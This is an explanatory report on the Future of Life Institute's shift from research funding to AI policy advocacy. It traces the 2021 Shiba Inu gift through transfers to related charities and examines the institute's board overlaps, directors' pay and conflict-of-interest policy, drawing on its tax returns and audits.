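# The Future of Life Institute's turn from research funding to policy advocacy and campaigning

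## What was the Future of Life Institute before it had an endowment?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce the largest risks from powerful technologies, mainly artificial intelligence but also nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Five people founded it in spring 2014, and for several years outsiders knew it mainly for its conferences and its grants to AI researchers. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency recorded at about $670 million. FLI has since become one of the most visible lobbying and campaigning organizations in AI policy. Whether the gift caused that turn or only expanded advocacy already under way depends on what FLI was doing between 2014 and 2020.

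### Founders, mission and terms

The founders were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and FLI's president; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, who went on to research AI safety at DeepMind; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They held a launch event at MIT in May 2014, according to the *Our history* timeline on FLI's website. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who did the early work.

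In the FLI press release *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) said FLI's mission was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop optimistic visions of the future. The current mission, on FLI's *About us* page, is to steer powerful technologies so that they help living things and do not cause large-scale disasters, and it omits the word "research". The omission may not mean much, since "initiatives" could already cover many activities, and FLI was calling itself a "volunteer-run research and outreach organization" in January 2015, as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

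FLI focuses on existential risk. On the FLI podcast episode *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019), Lucas Perry, then its project manager, defined an existential risk as one that could cause extinction or permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Under this definition, a collapse from which civilization never recovered would count even if people survived it.

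Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across all kinds of cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI has not always clearly distinguished the two. Its call for research proposals in the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) described AGI as AI that can, or can learn to, outperform humans on all cognitive tasks.

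### The research funder

FLI's first large project was a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which brought AI builders together with economists, lawyers and ethicists. An open letter followed, calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk then made the first large gift to FLI, $10 million earmarked for a global research program (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*).

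Nearly 300 applicants competed for grants in the first round. In July 2015 FLI announced that 37 teams would receive about $7 million over up to three years. Much of the work was technical. Several projects tried to get AI systems to learn what people want by watching how they behave, and another aimed to make systems explain their decisions. The round also paid for policy research. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports a $136,000 grant for a study of keeping AI weapons under "meaningful human control" and $1.5 million set aside for a research center run by Oxford and Cambridge, which, according to Kumar, was to study policy.

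The fullest outside account of the round comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that contributed $1,186,000. Musk's share was capped at $6 million, and FLI had to spread it evenly over three years, so any one-year or two-year project would leave part of the later years' money unused. Open Philanthropy's grant let FLI fund every proposal that the review panel ranked among the strongest, despite this restriction. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped review the applications as one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

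Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result and fairly frank about the problems, which were ordinary for a new organization like FLI running the first formal grant competition in its field. The schedule was compressed, and some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. FLI advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, which may have led some strong teams to withdraw and left deep learning, the technique behind most AI progress since, under-represented. Open Philanthropy also thought FLI's reliance on volunteers was cheap but "somewhat risky".

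FLI held its next conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, in California. The 146 participants helped to draft the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a statement of how AI development should go. A second grant round followed in 2018, again with Musk's money but restricted to AGI. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million, and ten of them shared $2 million. The two largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale for a program on AI governance and to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University for a formal study of how to control a universal AI.

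FLI planned to pay for this second round through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity into which a giver pays money, taking the tax deduction immediately and recommending grants over time. The charity legally owns the money and makes the payments, usually without disclosing which account each one came from. In 2018 FLI was to collect the applications, send them out for expert review and advise the fund on whom to pay. FLI published the winners' names and amounts, but money from a donor-advised fund can be very hard to trace when the giver publishes nothing.

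### The tax returns

Most US nonprofits must file a Form 990, an annual public return that lists their revenue, spending, assets and officers' pay. The figures below come from *Future Of Life Institute*, a page of data that the news organization ProPublica extracts from those filings.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | $178,919 |
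| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $1,241,906 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $2,346,541 |
| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |

FLI's revenue over the seven years totalled about $13.5 million, roughly a fiftieth of the value it recorded for the 2021 gift. Revenue did not come near $10 million in any year, so Musk's donation must have reached FLI's accounts in instalments, or partly by another route.

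Officers took no pay in any of these years. The entry for other salaries is also zero throughout, which is odd because FLI had a named core team of six by 2017. It may have paid them as contractors, whose fees go on a different line of the form. FLI was a very small organization, and its founders had other jobs. Tegmark said on the 2019 podcast that he helped lead FLI "on nights and weekends".

Apart from Musk, FLI's steadiest institutional donor was Open Philanthropy, whose grant records include general support of $100,000 to $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020. The $176,000 for 2020 equals more than a third of FLI's revenue that year.

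FLI spent most of its money on research while the grant rounds lasted. Its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) put the share at 61%, with another 26% for outreach and education, and in 2018 research took about three quarters. By this measure FLI was a research funder, but the shares reflect Musk's terms at least as much as FLI's preferences, since he gave the money for research and FLI could hardly spend it on anything else. They also leave out the work of volunteers and unpaid founders.

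### What counts as lobbying

Four kinds of work are easy to confuse here. Research funding is paying other people to do research. Policy advocacy is any legitimate attempt to change what governments do, such as briefings, comments on draft rules or expert testimony. Lobbying is the part of advocacy aimed at particular legislation. Campaigning is an attempt to influence the public or a profession through open letters, films, pledges and advertising, in the hope that this will put pressure on governments or companies.

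What counts as lobbying matters legally because FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, FLI may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities.

Nobody has ever defined "substantial" precisely, so the law lets most public charities choose a numerical test instead. A charity may then spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly spending on charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million a year. It may use no more than a quarter of that allowance to urge the public to contact legislators. A charity that spent as much as FLI did in 2020 could have spent about $94,000 on lobbying. A charity reaches the ceiling when its yearly spending is $17 million.

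These limits are looser than they appear because the tax definition of lobbying is narrow. It covers telling legislators or their staff what to do about a specific bill or resolution, and asking the public to press them on it. It excludes comments to a regulatory agency on the agency's own rules, and open letters that name no legislation. The numerical test measures spending, so unpaid work by volunteers doesn't count toward the limit. This gave the institute considerable freedom, since its officers took no salary.

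### Advocacy before the money

FLI was campaigning by its second year. In 2015 it joined the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh in an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It followed the letter with the short film *Slaughterbots* in 2017 and a pledge for companies and scientists in 2018.

The nuclear work was just as direct. In early 2017 FLI began working with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the coalition campaigning for a UN treaty to ban them. It collected signatures from more than 3,700 scientists in support of the talks and presented them to delegates during the March session. In June it showed the delegates a five-minute video of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts making the case for a ban. The treaty passed in July by 122 votes to one. FLI was helping with another group's campaign,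 and the vote would very probably have gone the same way without it, but it had learned how to get diplomats to look at scientists' signatures.

Jessica Cussins appears to have been the first hire FLI announced as a policy specialist. Kumar (2017) welcomed her as an "AI policy expert" in *FLI October, 2017 Newsletter*, more than three years before Buterin's gift. Her first two tasks were to help others put the Asilomar Principles into practice and to develop the campaign against autonomous weapons.

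In 2018 FLI worked with Kevin Kiley, a California assemblyman, on ACR 215, a concurrent resolution endorsing the principles, and the state legislature adopted it unanimously that August. A concurrent resolution records the legislature's opinion and binds no one, though FLI called this one a "new law". Resolutions still count as legislation for tax purposes, so helping a legislator develop one and seeking its passage would normally count as lobbying.

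FLI next added a senior advisor for government affairs, Jared Brown, who worked mainly in the United States and at the United Nations. He was not on the core team in the report for 2018 but held the post by December 2019. On the podcast where he introduced himself, ten people at FLI described their jobs. Four (Brown, Cussins, Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky, a physician working on autonomous weapons) were mostly concerned with policy or advocacy. Four more worked on the website, the podcasts or other communications. Only Perry mentioned handling research grants, alongside several other duties. During 2019 the policy staff commented on AI plans at the European Commission, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board and the US standards agency NIST, co-hosted a briefing at the California legislature and met the White House science office.

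Throughout 2020, FLI "actively supported and advocated for" the National AI Initiative Act in Congress, according to its *FLI January 2021 Newsletter* (2021). The act became law and authorized nearly $6.5 billion over five years for AI research and development, including $390 million for NIST to support work on managing AI risks and making systems trustworthy. FLI's original cause was safety research, and it was now seeking more federal money for it. FLI claims "a series of high-value successes" in the newsletter but doesn't show what it changed, so it is hard to say how much its support affected the outcome.

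FLI spent much of the rest of that year on work involving Europe and the UN. In June it published an open letter, with more than 120 signatures, urging the European Commission to plan for future AI capabilities and resist industry lobbying. Brown also worked on comments on the Commission's White Paper on AI, one of the projects that staff named as favorites on an FLI podcast. In August FLI published a formal policy position on autonomous weapons. In September it hosted a consultation on AI and peace, which FLI's *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022* (2022) linked to its role as a "co-champion" of the AI recommendation in the UN's plan for digital cooperation.

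FLI did all this in a year when it spent $468,809. Its total spending had fallen by more than four fifths since 2018, as the second grant round ended, while its policy work had grown. The move towards advocacy therefore came before the endowment. Part of the shift may reflect FLI's small budget, since half a million dollars is enough to write comments and meet officials but not to fund many laboratories.

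FLI's aims were also milder than they later became. On the 2019 podcast, Tegmark said the solution was "not to try to stop technology, it just ain't going to happen", and that people's wisdom in managing technology had to grow faster than its power. FLI ended 2020 with $2.36 million in net assets, enough for about five years at that year's rate of spending.

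## How did a cryptocurrency gift become an endowment, and where did the money go?

Shiba Inu (SHIB) is a cryptocurrency that its makers launched as a joke and named after a breed of dog. They sent Vitalik Buterin a very large number of the tokens without asking him. In 2021 investors bid up joke coins like SHIB, and his tokens became worth an enormous amount on paper.

According to a report by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin thought the rally was a bubble and hurried to get the tokens out of cold storage (a wallet kept offline). He sold some for ether, Ethereum's currency. Summify's *Vitalik Buterin*, a machine summary of a podcast interview, adds that he destroyed 90% of his SHIB, quoted at $6.7 billion, and gave away the rest. About half of what he gave went to CryptoRelief, a fund for COVID-19 relief in India, and the other half to FLI.

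FLI was one of several beneficiaries. A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, also lists about $4 million in ether for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, and $330 million for the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on aging.

### The sale

Buterin expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for its tokens. The quoted price of a coin is the price of the latest trade, which may have been very small. Multiplying that price by trillions of tokens gives a "book value" that may be impossible to collect, because a large seller soon runs out of buyers willing to pay the quoted price and has to sell the rest for less. SHIB seemed to have few serious buyers, so it was reasonable to expect FLI to recover only a few percent of the book value.

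FLI's proceeds were more than twenty times Buterin's upper estimate. TodayOnChain's *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI policy war chest*, a digest of a CoinDesk story about Buterin's later regrets, puts them at roughly $500 million. FLI alone had $537.1 million at the end of 2021, which rules out one possible reading of MEXC's wording, that FLI and CryptoRelief raised this sum between them.

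InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile published by the conservative Capital Research Center, gives another figure, $665.8 million. The two figures measure different things. A charity records donated property at its market value on the day it arrives, and if the charity later sells it for less, it records the difference as a loss. FLI's 2021 return, in data extracted by ProPublica, lists contributions of $670.5 million from all donors and a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. If FLI recorded the SHIB at $665.8 million and the whole loss came from selling it, the sale raised about $542 million, or 81 cents for each dollar of recorded value. The true figure may differ somewhat, since the loss could include losses on investments that FLI bought with the proceeds and sold before the year ended.

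How FLI sold so much is harder to establish, because a Form 990 gives only the total gain or loss on sales, without dates, prices or buyers. Sellers of large holdings usually spread their sales over weeks or months, or sell blocks privately to trading firms. FLI probably did one or both, because selling everything on the open market at once would have cost it far more than 19% of the recorded value. Buterin also seems to have underestimated demand for SHIB.

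FLI spent $16.1 million in 2021, more than in its previous seven years combined. Only about $191,000 of this was pay for officers and staff.

### The year the money left

A year later FLI had $11.6 million. The table follows its net assets through 2022, using the figures from the tax return.

| Step in 2022 | Change | Net assets after it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year | | $537,063,467 |
| Contributions | +$21,898 | $537,085,365 |
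| Dividends and interest | +$4,357,514 | $541,442,879 |
| Loss on assets sold | −$90,006,069 | $451,436,810 |
| Expenses, mostly grants | −$379,048,482 | $72,388,328 |
| Fall in value of assets not sold | −$60,810,824 | $11,577,504 |

The last step does not appear in the net loss of $464.7 million that FLI reported for the year, which alone would have left it with $72.4 million. Form 990 counts an investment gain or loss as revenue only when the charity sells the investment. Changes in the value of unsold investments appear later in the form, in a reconciliation of net assets. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, accounts for 2022 and 2023 that FLI filed with the German parliament's lobbying register, combine the two kinds of loss in one line of $150.8 million. Subtracting the $90.0 million lost on sales leaves $60.8 million, which accounts for the gap to within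 $10,000.

FLI lost $61 million on investments it hadn't sold, though it held only $11.4 million of investments at the end of the year. It probably gave many of them away. If a charity grants shares after their price has fallen, it has lost money on them without selling them.

FLI's investment losses that year equaled 28% of the assets it held at the start of the year. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by about 19%, so FLI either held riskier investments than a broad stock fund or sold at bad times.

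FLI lost about $273 million over 2021 and 2022, or 41% of the contributions it recorded in those years. The first $124 million was arguably never real money, since it was the gap between a quoted price and what buyers would pay. The other $150 million was a real loss, more than three times what FLI spent in 2025, its highest-spending year since 2022.

### Where the grants went

Grants to other charitable organizations made up $372.7 million of the 2022 expenses. FLI's own programs and administration cost $6.3 million.

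The largest transfer that can be traced from both the giver's and the recipient's side went to the Lightcone Foundation, a charity formed in Nevada in 2022. It is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong. The foundation's first tax return, reproduced by the nonprofit database Siviq, lists $162,587,667 from related organizations, which are legally separate but linked by shared control or directors. Two batches of publicly traded securities made up $112.6 million of this. These gifts of securities support the explanation above for FLI's losses on unsold assets.

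Lightcone had no employees in 2022. It made one grant, of $10 million, to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the charity through which FLI had planned to pay its 2018 research grants. Lightcone's investments fell slightly that year, and it ended the year with $147.7 million, mostly in listed securities, with some in hedge funds and private companies.

Kindora, a commercial database of funders, dates FLI's grant of the same $162,587,667 to 2025. This is almost certainly a labelling error, because the sum matches to the dollar and Lightcone's return covers 2022 and is marked as its first. Kindora also dates FLI's total assets of $6.3 million to 2025, but that is the figure for the end of 2024.

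The second transfer, about $25 million, went to the Future of Life Foundation, also new in 2022, whose stated purpose includes developing and supporting other institutions. Its first tax return, also on Siviq, shows $25,025,000 received and nothing spent. The public copy omits the giver's name, as the law allows, and the foundation did not mark the money as coming from a related organization. FLI is still the most likely source, and a calculation from the return's figures supports this.

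The arithmetic depends on a tax rule that may also explain why FLI set up new bodies. US law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it shows otherwise, and private foundations must pay a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying. Most charities avoid this status by showing that their support comes from many people. In general, about a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public, and gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of the total. Buterin's gift was so large that FLI could have failed this test, though the law lets charities exclude some unusual gifts.

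The Future of Life Foundation reported $500,718 in public support on its return, exactly 2% of its total support. That is the percentage the public support test gives when all the gifts come from a single donor. The foundation did not have to pass the test yet because new charities are exempt for their first five years.

A charity can also avoid becoming a private foundation by attaching itself to a public charity as a "supporting organization", which does not have to pass the test itself. Lightcone is a supporting organization, and its 2022 return lists FLI as another. Both name the Future of Life Foundation, which had spent nothing by the end of 2022, as the charity they support. The arrangement kept FLI outside the private foundation rules, which left it free to lobby within the ordinary limits. FLI may have chosen it for that reason, which would have been sensible for a charity planning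 more advocacy, but this is a guess.

Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation together account for $187.6 million of the 2022 grants, assuming that FLI supplied all of it, which leaves about $185.1 million. FLI's grants to charitable organizations came to $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024. Unless its ordinary grantmaking was exceptionally high in 2022, most of the remainder must have gone out in a few more large transfers. Schedule I of a charity's return lists each US organization to which it gave more than $5,000, so the recipients are public record. If a recipient was the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, however, Schedule I would show the sponsor but not who eventually benefited.

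### How the money comes back

Since 2022, most of FLI's funding has come from its related organizations. FLI's totals for the period come from the tax returns and, for 2025, from its audited *Financial Statements*, completed in June 2026.

| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670,530,459 | $549,531,672 | $16,065,773 | $537,063,467 |
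| 2022 | $21,898 | −$85,626,657 | $379,048,482 | $11,577,504 |
| 2023 | $4,874,714 | $4,717,340 | $16,317,712 | $1,207,674 |
| 2024 | $21,136,620 | $21,273,381 | $17,399,051 | $5,088,435 |
| 2025 | $45,234,659 | $45,386,506 | $46,191,762 | $4,277,841 |

In 2023 FLI spent mostly from its reserves, which fell to $1.2 million, less than a month's spending at that year's rate. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 show that it also received investments worth $4.25 million in 2023. In 2024 it received another $21.05 million in investments and sold most of the investments during the year to pay its bills. FLI's 2024 return, as shown by Siviq, lists the same amount as coming from related organizations. All other donors gave $86,620.

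According to the audit for 2025, Lightcone gave FLI $45,197,838 that year, over 99% of FLI's income, and everyone else gave $36,821. Lightcone was probably also the source of the 2023 and 2024 gifts, since it had large holdings of securities and existed to make grants.

These organizations also owe each other money, in amounts far smaller than the money from Lightcone. At the end of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308, mostly for staff and other costs that FLI had paid on its behalf, and FLI owed the foundation $430,343 for consulting fees. The Beneficial AI Foundation, another related charity, owed FLI $163,034. Such debts are ordinary for organizations that share costs.

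On its website, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls Buterin's gift "large and unconditional" and says it partly serves as an endowment that helps guarantee FLI's independence. On its page about 2025 finances, FLI reports limited fundraising and says "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between income and spending. The auditors, however, counted Lightcone's $45.2 million as income, and by their figures the gap was only about $0.8 million.

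The two descriptions are consistent if FLI regards Lightcone's assets as its own reserve and leaves Lightcone's payments out of its income. It appears to have done this before. InfluenceWatch quotes FLI's stated income for 2023 as $624,714, which is exactly its contributions for that year minus the $4.25 million in investments. Treating the group's money as a single fund is reasonable, and arguably more informative than the audit, which makes an old gift look like new income. But a reader of the website could easily miss that the "endowment" belongs to another legal entity.

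The word "endowment" also suggests more permanence than the figures do. A university endowment typically pays out 4% or 5% of its value each year so that it can last indefinitely. A board can choose to treat a fund as "functioning as" an endowment and still spend all of it. Lightcone's 2025 payment to FLI equaled 31% of everything Lightcone had held three years earlier.

That payment financed a rapid expansion. FLI's expenses other than grants to organizations rose from $6.3 million in 2022 to $7.1 million in 2023, $10.1 million in 2024 and $19.5 million in 2025. Marketing and communications grew fastest, from under $1 million in 2023 to $5.8 million in 2025. Grants also rose sharply, to $26.7 million in 2025, and still made up more than half of total spending. FLI therefore remained a funder, though grants can pay for advocacy as well as research.

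### What is left

Lightcone's balance at the end of 2022 allows a rough estimate of its remaining reserve. Siviq and Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation* both have only its 2022 return, but FLI's accounts show some of the money that left Lightcone later. If Lightcone supplied the investments of 2023, the related-organization money of 2024 and the grant of 2025, it would have paid FLI $70.5 million in three years, leaving $77 million before any investment returns.

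Lightcone may also have been funding the Future of Life Foundation. Longterm Wiki's *Future Of Life Foundation*, a weak source because it is machine-written, reports that the foundation received another $15.7 million in 2023 and $18.1 million in 2024. FLI can't have supplied all of this, because each sum is larger than FLI's total grants for that year. If Lightcone supplied it all, the $77 million falls to about $43 million.

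Investment returns raise the estimate again. At 7% a year, with each year's grants paid at the end of the year, Lightcone would have finished 2025 with about $108 million, or $71 million if it also paid for the Future of Life Foundation. Shares rose much faster than 7% in those years, so a portfolio mostly in shares could have left it with considerably more. New outside gifts would also have increased the balance, while grants to other recipients would have reduced it. On the 7% figures, Lightcone could have funded FLI at the 2025 rate until some time between mid-2027 and spring 2028.

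Lightcone's tax returns for 2023 and later would resolve much of this, because they must list its assets and the US organizations it pays. A charity must show its three most recent returns to anyone who asks. No tax return would show where the $10 million that Lightcone put into its donor-advised fund went, because the sponsoring charity does not report which account each grant came from.

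## Who controls the institute, and what does it disclose?

FLI's five founders still make up its whole board. The institute's *Our people* page lists Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn. No other director appears in ProPublica's data from the tax returns for 2014 to 2024, a period in which FLI grew from a volunteer group into an organization that could give away $373 million in twelve months.

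Two of the five directors, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, are married. A third, Aguirre, is FLI's chief executive, so he sits on the board that supervises him, which is common in US nonprofits. He and Tegmark also founded the Foundational Questions Institute together. These three hold a majority of the board's five votes, and FLI has paid all of them. Of the other two directors, Tallinn has given FLI money, and Krakovna went to work for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

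Aguirre is now FLI's "President and CEO" and Tegmark its "Founder and Chair", but some sources name Tegmark as president. Every return up to 2024 lists him in that role, and *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) still called him president on October 20, 2025, so the change probably came later. FLI's accounts of June 2026 refer to an "Executive Director", Aguirre's old title, which might put the change in the second half of 2026. This is weak evidence, because FLI's profile *Anthony Aguirre* gives him both the old and new titles. He had been executive director since at least 2022, so the new titles may only describe how FLI already worked.

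### Overlapping boards

FLI's directors also run several other charities. The table combines Aguirre's board seats, taken from FLI's audited accounts for 2025, with posts listed in the other charities' tax returns. Tegmark's posts come mostly from Civic Intelligence's *Max Tegmark*, a page that matches returns by name alone, but his name is unusual enough that a mix-up is unlikely.

| Organization | FLI directors known to hold posts | Year |
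|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark, Aguirre, Tallinn | 2022 |
| Future of Life Foundation | Aguirre | 2025 |
| Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia | Aguirre | 2025 |
| Future of Life Action and Research | Aguirre | 2025 |
| Wise Ancestors, Windfall Trust | Aguirre | 2025 |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Tegmark | 2024 |
| Civil Liberties Foundation | Tegmark | 2024 |
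| Social AI Research Institute | Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark | 2024 |
| Improve the News Foundation | Tegmark | 2023 |

A shared director doesn't by itself make two charities related organizations for tax purposes. Some of these bodies are also tiny. The Social AI Research Institute, for instance, owed one of its officers $6,361.

Lightcone matters most because it supplied 99% of FLI's income in 2025. Lightcone's 2022 return, reproduced by Siviq, lists four voting directors, all of them FLI directors, and counts one as independent. Form 990 uses "independent" in a narrow financial sense. A director qualifies if neither the charity nor a related organization employs them, they earned no more than $10,000 from those organizations as a contractor that year, and neither they nor their family had certain reportable dealings with those organizations, such as loans. A director can still qualify after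 giving the charity any amount of money, or while sitting on the boards of both the charity giving a grant and the one receiving it.

The independent director must have been Tallinn, because FLI paid the other three in 2022. Lightcone reported that he averaged 0.1 hours a week on its work, or about five hours a year. Charities often fill in these estimates carelessly, but the entry does not suggest close supervision of such a large fund. By the same test, at most two of FLI's own five directors, Tallinn and Krakovna, could have counted as independent that year.

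Lightcone reported that it had no members and that no other person or body could elect its directors or approve their decisions. It also reported that a majority of its directors, which means at least three of the four, made up a majority of the board of the Future of Life Foundation, the charity it exists to support.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. The three charities have similar missions, common directors make it less likely that money given for one purpose is spent on another, and money that moves between the charities stays in charitable hands. But when FLI and Lightcone deal with each other, the same people act for both. Lightcone reported identifying no conflicts of interest in 2022, the year of the transfer from FLI. That is defensible if a conflict means a chance of private gain, but it also means that nobody treated the shared boards as a problem to manage.

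### Pay

FLI paid its directors nothing until 2021. The figures below come from its tax returns and exclude benefits, which added $38,783 to Aguirre's pay in 2024.

| Year | Aguirre | Tegmark | Chita-Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2021 | $62,118 | $0 | $0 |
| 2022 | $391,144 | $466,421 | $91,827 |
| 2023 | $466,686 | $409,755, from a related organization | $27,077 |
| 2024 | $474,839 | $457,840, from a related organization | $0 |

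Tallinn and Krakovna took no pay in any of these years. In 2022 the three paid directors received 46% of FLI's salary spending. Their share has since fallen, partly because FLI hired more staff and partly because Tegmark's pay moved elsewhere. Aguirre's 2024 salary was about 1.8 times that of FLI's next-highest earner, Emilia Javorsky, who runs its Futures program.

The directors' workload grew along with their pay. According to Civic Intelligence, Tegmark's reported hours at FLI rose from five a week in 2020 to 15 in 2021 and 33 in 2022. He and Aguirre are also professors, so their FLI salaries are large for part-time work, though both could probably have earned more at an AI company.

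FLI's returns do not name the related organization that has paid Tegmark since 2023. It seems not to be the Beneficial AI Foundation, which he heads, although the sum of $457,840 also appears beside his name on that foundation's 2024 return. Civic Intelligence lists the sum in a "benefits" column and gives his pay from the foundation as zero. For Lightcone in 2022, the same column shows $466,421, which Lightcone's own return identifies as pay from FLI. The column therefore seems to include pay from related organizations, not just from the organization filing the return.

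The Future of Life Foundation is the most likely source of Tegmark's pay. At the end of 2025, FLI owed the foundation money for consulting fees that the foundation had paid on FLI's behalf. That would fit with the foundation paying Tegmark for his work at FLI, but the fees could equally have gone to other people. Lightcone also remains possible, though it had no employees in 2022.

The Future of Life Institute's auditors report two payments to directors for 2025 but don't name the recipients. One director received $470,826 through payroll. This is almost certainly Aguirre, who was the only director on FLI's payroll the year before and earned nearly the same salary. Another received $333,185 in consulting fees. Tegmark is the best guess, since no other director besides Aguirre had earned anything close to that. If so, FLI had gone back to paying him directly for at least part of his work.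 FLI has to list directors' pay by name in its Form 990 for 2025, which is due by mid-November 2026 even with the usual extension.

### The conflict-of-interest policy

The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* took effect on February 24, 2024, about a year after the press reported that FLI had offered a grant to a far-right Swedish newspaper. A director who notices a potential conflict, "whether financial or otherwise", must tell the board and provide the relevant facts. The director may explain their view but must then leave the meeting while the other directors decide whether a conflict exists and, if so, whether to go ahead with the deal. They must consider whether the deal is fair and serves FLI, and whether FLI could reasonably get better terms elsewhere. The policy also covers dealings with close relatives and with organizations that employ them.

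The policy is stricter about pay. Anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from FLI, directly or indirectly, must stay out of decisions on directors' pay. The remaining directors must compare salaries at similar organizations and record their reasons and votes. These requirements closely follow a procedure in US tax rules under which the authorities presume a salary is reasonable unless they can show otherwise.

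These rules are sound on paper, but on a board of five, recusals can leave few people to apply them. Aguirre has to leave when the board sets his salary. Tegmark probably should too, if the organization that pays him got its money from FLI, and then it would be awkward for his wife to stay. That would leave Tallinn and Krakovna, who have worked with the other three since 2014. FLI may bring in outside experts to advise on pay, but the policy does not require it.

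Tegmark's pay could be exempt from even this check. When FLI shares an employee with another organization, its board may let that organization set the salary if the board first confirms that the organization has a sound procedure and follows it. This rule is sensible when the other organization is a university, but if the Future of Life Foundation or Lightcone pays Tegmark, much the same people may be checking their own procedure.

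The policy treats shared board seats more leniently than pay. Serving as a director of another nonprofit that raises money from the same donors is not in itself a conflict, and neither is a joint project with that nonprofit. A large grant between FLI and Lightcone is harder to classify, because the policy's definition of a potential conflict includes a "conflicting fiduciary duty", a legal duty to put another organization's interests first. If the board had applied that definition strictly to the Lightcone transfer in 2022, four of the five directors would have had to leave the room, and Krakovna alone would have decided where the $162.6 million went.

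ProPublica marks only FLI's 2022 return as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions. Such transactions can be quite ordinary, such as pay for a director's relative. The details would be in Schedule L of the return, which is public.

### Donors and investors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its *Finances* page that it takes no money from governments, Big Tech or companies trying to build AGI, such as Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The accounts are consistent with this. Gifts from outside its related organizations were so small in 2024 and 2025 that any corporate money among them would hardly have mattered. Lightcone could in principle have taken corporate money and passed it on to FLI, but all the contributions it received in 2022 came from related organizations.

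The rule covers companies but not their owners or employees, so it would not stop Musk from making another personal gift like his 2015 one. It also covers donations but not investments. Lightcone held $129.5 million in publicly traded securities at the end of 2022, and any broad stock fund would have included Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. FLI mentions no investment policy on the page, and the tax return gives totals by asset type without naming companies.

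FLI also says that Buterin has no "formal or informal role" in its decisions. Outsiders can't verify that he has no informal role, but the available evidence supports FLI. He holds no board seat, his gift came without conditions, and he has since said publicly that he regrets where some of the money went, which suggests he had little influence over how it was spent. His absence leaves FLI unusually free, however. Most charities have to persuade donors every year that they are spending well, whereas FLI has had to persuade Lightcone, whose directors in 2022 all came from FLI's board.

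Tallinn's ties are the hardest to reconcile with FLI's claims of independence. He was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021. On its finances page, FLI acknowledges that he has donated to it but does not mention these investments. It says that he is one of five directors, all under the same conflict-of-interest policy, and that no other donor influences its positions. This implies that Tallinn does, as any director would.

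The policy does not fit such investments well. Each year directors must list the bodies they own or run "with which the Corporation has a relationship". FLI takes no money from Anthropic, so Tallinn may never have had to list his stake. Directors also have a broader duty to disclose potential conflicts, which ought to cover the stake, but the procedure that follows disclosure is mainly about transactions. An investor in AI companies is more likely to have a conflict over what FLI says about regulating them.

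FLI's main demands run against Tallinn's financial interests, since a ban on superintelligence would probably lower the value of Anthropic shares. The more realistic worry is that he might, perhaps without noticing, steer FLI towards rules that would burden Anthropic less than its competitors. There is no evidence that he has done so, and a short public statement of his holdings and of when he recuses himself from discussions would do much to resolve this concern. The same applies to Krakovna's job at DeepMind.

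### What FLI publishes

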